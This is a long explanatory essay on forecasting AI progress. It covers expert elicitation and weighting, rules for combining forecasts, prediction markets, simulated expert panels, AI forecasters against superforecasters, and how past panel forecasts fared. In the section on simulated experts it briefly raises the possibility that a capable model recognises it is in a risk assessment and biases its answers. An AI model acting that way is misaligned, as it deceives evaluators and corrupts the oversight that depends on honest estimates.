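Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, studied single-number predictions using a larger collection of 530 experts and 580 test questions. Compared with an equally weighted combination of the experts' medians, taking the median of their combined distributions was 46% better with equal weights and 65% better with performance weights. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and using it, which doesn't require testing them.

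Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure validly. Later cross-validation results count against the strong form of this view, though much of that evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors. But the objection is stronger for AI scenarios, because the test questions in Cooke's model have to call on the same skill as the target questions. An expert who can give good ranges for last year's spending on data centres may have no special insight into whether AI will transform society by 2040.

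LEAP's near-term questions could eventually serve as test questions for its experts. Questions about AI outcomes in 2026 and 2027 would be more relevant than trivia about the field, but researchers would still have to assume that experts who are well calibrated on them are also well calibrated on questions about 2040.

### Combining three answers

The choice of rule for combining forecasts matters most when experts disagree widely. The table shows four rules applied to the three experts' forecasts of 5%, 20% and 80% for an event. The performance weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the largest on the lowest forecast. The last column shows the results if the lowest forecast is 0.1% instead of 5%.

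| Rule | 5%, 20%, 80% | 0.1%, 20%, 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35% | 33% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 9% |
| Performance weights | 17% | 14% |

The geometric mean of odds uses each probability divided by the chance that the event won't happen, which gives odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 4. Their product is 0.053, and the cube root of that is 0.375, which corresponds to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or 27%.

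The mean makes sense if you think one of the three experts is right and have no idea which. It hardly changes when the sceptic moves from 5% to 0.1%, although she now thinks the event is about fifty times less likely. With the geometric mean of odds, the same change cuts the forecast by two-thirds, and a single answer of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero. The median stays at 20%, which protects the forecast from careless answers but also ignores what a well-informed outlier might know.

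The performance-weighted forecast depends on which experts do well on the test. If the weights were reversed, so that the expert who said 80% had a weight of 0.6, the combined forecast would be about 55%. A panel that weights its members by performance therefore needs good evidence that the test measures the right skill.

Means have another problem when experts forecast amounts, because one huge answer can swamp the mean, as "never" did in the AI Impacts survey. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Adding more experts may not stabilize the mean, because another huge answer eventually arrives. This is a good reason for panels such as LEAP to report medians for most amounts.

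### Tournaments and prediction markets

A forecasting tournament also relies on people's judgement, but it ranks participants by their accuracy over many questions. Entrants don't need credentials, and the organisers can find out who forecasts well. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded a series of geopolitical tournaments from 2011 to 2015, in which researchers first identified superforecasters.

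A prediction market replaces the scoring rule with trading. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying at 30 cents, and buying pushes the price up. Traders with better information have a reason to bet more, so their views affect the price more without anyone having to test them first.

For a 2017 paper, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the IARPA tournament to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities directly. Over two seasons, the groups forecast 261 events. The market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the stated probabilities. But stated probabilities from people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and adjusted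 the averages, which tend to be too cautious.

The random assignment and the number of events make this strong evidence that discussion and performance weights improve accuracy. It also suggests that a one-shot survey with equal weights is less accurate than it could be. But the events were resolved within months, which gave the researchers the track records they needed to set the weights.

Markets have particular trouble with distant dates because traders' money is tied up until the outcome. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 if an event happens, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. In late 2026, she would pay at most about 58 cents for the contract if she were certain of the event, and 29 cents if she thought it had an even chance. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, but a payout is no use to winners killed by the catastrophe they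 predicted. Tournaments have to wait just as long for an outcome, but they don't tie up anyone's money. The XPT used the tournament format for questions about AI as far off as 2100.

### Extrapolating from data

For some outcomes, researchers can use a trend instead of an expert panel. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production has doubled, a pattern called Wright's law. At 20% per doubling, three doublings cut the cost to 51% (0.8³) of its starting level. A probabilistic model also uses past deviations from the trend to estimate how far costs may stray from it, so the forecast range is wider for dates further ahead.

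Jing Meng and colleagues compared such models with expert elicitation in a 2021 paper on energy technologies. They checked expert forecasts for six technologies against the costs observed in 2019, and did the same for model forecasts generated from data available in various past years. The models did better overall, with ranges that contained the observed cost much more often and medians that were closer to it. But both models and experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. In forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

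The study covers only six technologies, and their results are far from independent because related energy markets share many of the same shocks. It is still a warning for AI panels, because experts who knew their technologies well gave ranges that were too narrow and forecasts that were too pessimistic about progress. The models' ranges were safer partly because their width was based on the past record rather than on anyone's judgment of what was plausible.

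Researchers can extrapolate some AI trends in the same way, such as spending on computing power or the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Sarma and colleagues, central estimates for human-level AI from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey's estimate for machines doing every task is 2047. The definitions differ, so the gap can't be attributed to method alone.

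A trend in computing power also doesn't forecast human-level AI by itself, because someone has to judge how much computing power such a system would need, and that judgement largely determines the forecast date. For a question like LEAP's on whether AI will be a technology of the century, no data series comes close to measuring the outcome. Where a series does exist, it may not stay useful for long, since Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Extrapolation works best as a check on panel estimates of near-term, measurable outcomes.

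### Scenarios without probabilities

Other planners write scenarios much like LEAP's but choose not to assign them probabilities. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell made this approach famous in the early 1970s, when they asked managers to think through a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973. They wanted to change how managers thought. If one scenario had a probability of 60%, the managers might plan for that one and forget the others.

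The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also gave no probabilities when it published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in 2000. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers would then make up their own, knowing less than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on future human choices, and that scientists can't derive probabilities for those choices as they might for a physical system.

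Sarma and colleagues take a similar position on AI. They recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios and focus on the ones that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. They point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This works when the decision is the same across the range of plausible probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on a plan that would save $500 million if AI progress is rapid. The plan is worth the money at any probability above 2%, so the decision is the same whether the true figure is closer to the economists' 14% or to LEAP's first-wave average of 23%. If the plan would save only $50 million, it is worth the money only above 20%, so the government would fund it at 23% but not at 14%. A government dividing a limited budget among many scenarios will face cases like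 the second, and its funding choices will give the scenarios weights even if no one writes them down.

### Elicitation inside models of AI risk

Researchers can also break a large question into smaller ones that experts know more about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do this for dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. A risk model divides an attack into steps and assigns each a probability. Some of these probabilities come from test results and incident records, and experts estimate the rest.

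Breaking up a question helps only if the modeller recombines the parts correctly. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a future AI system has a 50% chance of being good enough for each. If the three chances are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that the system can carry out the whole attack. If one underlying skill determines success at every step, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. Asking experts how the parameters are related takes a lot of work, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs and one with ten parameters has 45.

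The workshop compared three possible sources of judgement. Specialists in a field give the most valid answers, but few of them know enough about AI. Some skilled generalist forecasters may do nearly as well on certain tasks, but nobody has established whether they can estimate how much a given AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack. The third source is a language model prompted to answer as an expert would, which is cheap and always available.

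### Panels of simulated experts

Ross and Ross (2026) use an extreme version of the third option in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed. They had a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts cover policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and international affairs. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach a consensus on each item and record any dissent.

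The simulated panel chose 15 factors, each with three possible states, which allows more than 14 million combinations. For every pair of factors, it scored how strongly each state of one hinders or supports each state of the other, from −3 to +3, and rated its confidence. The researchers then ran many simulations, varying the scores randomly, with more variation where confidence was low and for later years. A scenario counts as consistent if each factor is in the state that the other factors favour most.

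Human experts would need a lot of patience to make so many judgements. The simulation also produces a transcript of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily likely, and the transcript doesn't show that the scores are right.

Five simulated experts are also not five independent sources. If each member of a panel has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* members has an error variance of:

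*v* × [*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*]

With five independent experts, this is 0.2*v*. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.92*v*, so the other four add almost nothing. Nobody has published the correlation for this panel, but five experts from the same model are likely to share many of their mistakes. Ross and Ross suggest using different AI models as the experts, which should help somewhat.

Jackson and colleagues mention recent work in which estimates from AI-simulated experts correlated highly with those of human experts or with known values. A high correlation shows that the model ranks risks sensibly, but not that its numbers are accurate. The correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were exactly ten times too high. Jackson and colleagues also say the method is circular, because researchers would be using AI systems to estimate the dangers of similarly built systems. A more capable model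 might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers.

### AI forecasters and skilled humans

Forecasting tournaments provide the outside check that simulated panels lack. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, half the questions come from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement.

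Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) also criticizes the reliance on human scores from a single exercise in 2024. It adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and barely updated their answers, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

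Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), calculates that a forecaster who repeated the displayed price would score 70.9 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

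Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The best AI system and the best humans therefore look similar on these questions, but anyone could have achieved most of their accuracy by using the market price as a forecast. Questions about AI in 2040 seldom have a good market price to start from.

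Metaculus, the public prediction site, uses a new team of human forecasters in its tournaments. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions that both groups answered. The bots' average score relative to the humans was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, also too small a gap to distinguish from chance.

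Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. But in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition, two AI systems took the top places in early September, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his new view. As far as anyone can measure, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as teams of skilled humans on questions that resolve within months.

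The tournaments also provide evidence on how to combine forecasts. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. The organisers had picked the ten best bots in the spring, on questions that the humans didn't answer, so the small team didn't do better just because its members were chosen after the results were known. Bots are not human experts, but this fits Cooke's view that a record of accuracy can matter more than extra members.

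### From months to decades

Forecasters can succeed on short-term questions through habits that fail on long-term ones. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is usually sensible over three months, but many things that rarely change in any one quarter will have changed after 15 years.

Small errors in short-term forecasts also add up over many years. Suppose a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening in any quarter, and a forecaster believes the chance is 0.5%. On quarterly questions, her error adds 0.000025 to her expected Brier score, so even thousands of questions might not reveal it. Over 14 years, or 56 quarters, the true chance of the breakthrough is 1 − 0.99⁵⁶, or 43%, but her estimate is 1 − 0.995⁵⁶, or 24%. Two forecasters with nearly the same record on short-term questions could therefore disagree by almost 20 percentage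 points about whether it will happen by 2040.

Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. They also told him that when an AI forecaster is asked to assume that a fast-progress view of AI is correct, it raises its estimates for everything related to AI without working out what the assumption implies. This is a serious weakness for questions like LEAP's, which ask what would follow from rapid progress.

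Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to study the problem. They can replay a saved game many times to see how often an outcome occurs under a given condition, or change one thing to see what it causes. A game is much simpler than the world, but it gives researchers many futures that start from the same point, which they don't have for AI scenarios.

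Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. Alexander's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and ask it to forecast them. Researchers would need to ensure that no trace of those events remained and avoid choosing questions that seem important only in hindsight. Even then, the test would measure how well AI systems forecast a past period, which may have had fewer surprises than the next one.

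## How accurate have panel forecasts about AI been?

The most thorough check so far comes from the XPT, whose participants made their forecasts in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they stopped revising their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting exercise whose organisers recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Each person first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. Finally, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group for a second debate and another round of forecasts. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030.

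By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results. Three are language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

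| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three tests, the percentages presumably refer to a score at least as high as the one achieved, since any exact score is very unlikely.

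Both groups expected slower progress than they got, but how much this counts against them depends on how closely related the four questions were. All four results landed in the top 20.1% of what the superforecasters expected. If the questions were unrelated, the probability of this for a well-calibrated group would be 0.201⁴, or about 1 in 600. For the experts, all four landed in the top 43.5%, which has a probability of 0.435⁴, or about 1 in 28. But the questions were related, because better language models raised all the scores together. If the results had been perfectly correlated, they would count as a single question, and the probabilities would be 20% and 44%. The actual probabilities lie somewhere between these extremes. The results are therefore decent evidence that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress, and weak evidence that the experts were.

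Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress, and the true scores fell far into the upper tail of their predictions. Both exercises included the MATH benchmark, so their results are not fully independent.

The XPT's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts in each field expected more from its technology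 than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

### Who did best, and what it says about the long run

Over all 38 questions, these differences largely cancelled out. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank near the 3rd percentile.

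The typical participant in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover every subject in the tournament, not only AI, and a no-change rule would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

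The organisers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. But when the researchers compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The benchmark results therefore don't show that the AI experts were right to give much higher probabilities of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did.

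This result is evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk, but it can't rule out a weak one, because a score from a few dozen questions depends partly on luck. Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as 0.4 × √0.3, or about 0.22, and a true correlation of 0.2 as about 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation below roughly 0.15 could plausibly be due to chance, so the study would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.2.

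### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP's panelists made their forecasts at least three years after the XPT's and knew how quickly language models had improved. In the panel's fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best accuracy of any AI system on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the official result for 2026 will be at least that high.

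A level that the median expert expected in five years therefore arrived within weeks. But the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points. The 14% forecast equals about two problems, and the result was five. A reader of the report pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the question had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models had together.

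Luck could also have raised the top score. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average has about a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. The question was about the best score of any model, so one lucky result would be enough. The forecast was too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% probably overstates how much the experts misjudged AI's ability to program.

When the survey opened on 20 April, the record on METR's software tasks was only 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts forecast 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to that forecast.

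About 84% of the rise the experts expected over eight months had therefore happened in less than three weeks. The record can only go up, so 3.4 hours was a good forecast only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year. The same panel gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take until 2030 only if each one took around three years. A single new model doesn't establish a rate of progress, but 2030 now looks late.

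### Two forecasts about mathematics

Aigazine, a website that summarised LEAP's first results, reports that 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to solve the FrontierMath test by 2030. Later scores are hard to compare with this forecast because the test has changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may have lowered earlier scores, because a correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as "No".

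In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since it announced the prizes in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave no more than 10%.

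Panelists with high estimates often cited a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. That problem is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid becoming infinite. One expert with a low estimate cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from being able to say "anything serious" about any of the problems.

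In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. It released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but reported some controversy. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and promised a "deliberately unhurried" evaluation.

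*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, then showed that one estimate in the written proof is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code, so the computer check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, adds that people have not verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem.

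Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the Riemann proof on 20 November and said he had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the proof and the way the code states the problem. Nobody has read the whole argument. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but awarded no prize.

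OpenAI has also claimed to have solved part of a third problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists OpenAI had asked to assess the proof accepted it in November. The proof covers only the first half of the problem, so it would not count as a solution.

LEAP's forecast scores may now depend more on the rules than on the mathematics. The Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, and several panelists gave low estimates for 2027 and 2030 for this reason. The median forecast of 10% will get a very poor Brier score of 0.81 if LEAP's judges accept one of the proofs by the end of 2027, but an excellent 0.01 if they wait for the institute. A panelist who thought AI was nowhere near solving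 such a problem could then get the same score as one who expected the proofs but gave a low estimate because of the prize rules.

Other forecasters were also cautious. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In December 2024, 225 Metaculus users in *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* collectively gave a 40% chance that the next solution to a Millennium Problem would come from AI. This question was about who would solve one first, so users could give 40% and still expect to wait decades.

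### Slower than expected

The examples so far are mostly tests of AI's abilities. Forecasts about other aspects of AI have erred in the opposite direction. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions on Metaculus. Anyone can forecast there, so the participants were a crowd rather than an expert panel. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

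For each question, he looked at where the true value fell in the crowd's predicted distribution. A position of 0.9 means the crowd had given a 90% chance to a lower value. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Across all 69 questions, a standard statistical test found no departure from an even spread.

But errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. When a forecast was too high, it was often much too high. The true value fell in the lowest tenth of the predicted range more often than in the next four-tenths, whereas with a well-calibrated crowd it would fall in the lowest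 tenth only a quarter as often as in the next four.

Prieto doubts these results show that AI's real-world effects lag behind its test scores. Some of the questions about computing power concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

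The crowd's overall accuracy was unimpressive. On a scale where zero means spreading one's probability evenly over the possible values, it scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the horizon grew, which would be more encouraging for forecasts of 2030 if his estimate were more precise. Its margin of error is 0.002 points in either direction per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, accuracy could still fall by 0.7 points for each extra year, which would eliminate the crowd's advantage over an even spread.

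In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Their median date for an AI that could win the World Series of Poker was around 2020. In July 2019, the program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, though it never entered that event. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. They did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, until around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

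About half of all events should come before their median forecast dates, so a median isn't wrong just because the event comes earlier or later. Measuring calibration would require judging all 32 milestones under fixed rules. Still, one of these forecasts was about right, one was too early and one was a quarter of a century too late, so a single correction that assumes AI researchers are always too cautious would help little. In these examples, as in the Metaculus tournament, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on a written test, while the physical task took longer than they expected.

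Panels have almost no track record on AI adoption. LEAP's first adoption forecasts come due in 2027, when the median expert expects AI to use 4% of American electricity and AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved drugs. Adoption may also be hard to measure. The experts expect about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to be "AI-engaged" in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. Researchers will judge this from the papers' abstracts, and some panelists gave low forecasts because they thought AI would become too ordinary for authors to mention, like the use of a computer. Those low forecasts could prove accurate even if AI spreads faster than anyone expected.

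### From test scores to scenarios

The average LEAP panelist expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Panels have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, which is some reason to think this figure is too low as well. The underestimates come from several groups of people over about five years. LEAP's scenarios also describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so slow adoption wouldn't count against "rapid".

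But the scenario also requires household robots that can fix plumbing and an AI agent that can negotiate a film contract, and no benchmark result in the record covers similar tasks. AI's test scores may also rise quickly because companies can train their systems on similar problems, which is much harder for plumbing. Most resolved questions had horizons of three years or less, whereas LEAP's first panelists forecast more than five years ahead, and some of their other questions run to 2040.

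The number of benchmark misses is also misleading because the misses are not independent, just as five simulated experts from one AI model are not five independent sources. If every pair among 40 questions has a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as two independent questions. Forty benchmark forecasts that all proved too low might therefore show little more than that AI progress from 2022 to 2026 was faster than people expected. Forecasters who noticed this may already have raised their estimates for the next period. If so, a reader who raises them again would count the same surprise twice.

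The outcome in 2030 will not settle whether 23% was a good estimate. Suppose, for simplicity, that 23% was the panel's probability of rapid progress, that a critic put it at 50%, and that a reader initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If progress is rapid, the reader should give the critic a 68% chance of being right, because the critic gave that outcome a 50% chance and the panel gave it 23%. If progress isn't rapid, the reader should give the panel a 61% chance of being right, because the panel gave that outcome a 77% chance and the critic gave it 50%.

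A single outcome can be stronger evidence of forecasters' accuracy when some of them called it nearly impossible. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99% divided by 91%).

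Researchers can check probabilities directly against outcomes on platforms with many short-term questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Detecting a modest error takes many questions, and LEAP's scenario question will have only one outcome. If events that a panel calls 23% likely happen 30% of the time, researchers would need about 300 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

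Since the panelists were predicting a vote, the outcome will be a percentage, which allows finer scoring than a yes or no. The average forecast of 23% will have been close if 25% of the panel choose "rapid" in December 2030, and far off if 80% do. But all the voters will be judging the same world, so a close match could still come from luck about AI, or from predicting colleagues' opinions better than the technology.

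## How should an estimate move as its target date approaches?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040, but researchers who repeat the question before then can check whether a forecaster's successive estimates are coherent. Coherent estimates for the same event follow certain rules, whatever the outcome. Researchers need those rules to recognise drift, a systematic revision in one direction that new evidence doesn't explain.

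A panelist should not be able to predict the direction of her own next revision. If Ana, a hypothetical panelist, says 40% today but is sure she will say 30% next year, she already has her reason for the lower number and should say 30% now.

### Why coherent revisions average zero

Suppose Ana will learn exactly one of several pieces of news before the next wave, where "nothing happened" also counts as news. By the law of total probability, her estimate today is:

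P(event) = P(news 1) × P(event if news 1) + P(news 2) × P(event if news 2) + …

If a forecaster updates coherently, the probability she now gives the event if a particular piece of news arrives is the estimate she will give next year after hearing that news. Today's estimate is therefore the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she is to give each one, so her average revision is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

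A fall can still be much more likely than a rise. If Ana gives rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and will eventually learn whether it happened, her estimate has a 77% chance of falling 23 points and a 23% chance of rising 77 points, so the expected change is zero. But the estimate for an unlikely scenario will usually decline, and a panel that goes from 23% to 15% to 8% may have done nothing wrong.

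The average also depends on Ana's own beliefs. If AI advances faster than she thought likely, she may raise her estimate in wave after wave without being able to predict any of the rises, even if someone who understood the technology better could have. A run of rises on one question could therefore come from drift or from a forecaster who was repeatedly surprised.

### An event that keeps not happening

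Suppose Ana thinks a certain breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, provided it hasn't happened already. At the end of 2025, fifteen years remain until the end of 2040, so the chance that it happens by then is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

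Ana has learned nothing that changes her view of the technology, yet her estimate has fallen by more than half. This is coherent because in 2025 she also saw a 23% chance that the breakthrough would come by the end of 2030, which would have raised her estimate to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is:

0.226 × 100% + 0.774 × 40.1% = 53.7%

A survey that repeats its question only while a predicted breakthrough hasn't happened will record the estimates that fall and miss those that jump to 100%. Its estimates will therefore go down even if the forecasters are unbiased.

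Researchers can avoid this by keeping the resolved questions in their averages. If a panel gave 54% to each of 100 such breakthroughs in 2025, about 23 of them should have happened by the end of 2030. The average for the remaining 77 would be 40%, but the average for all 100 would still be about 54%, counting those that happened as 100%.

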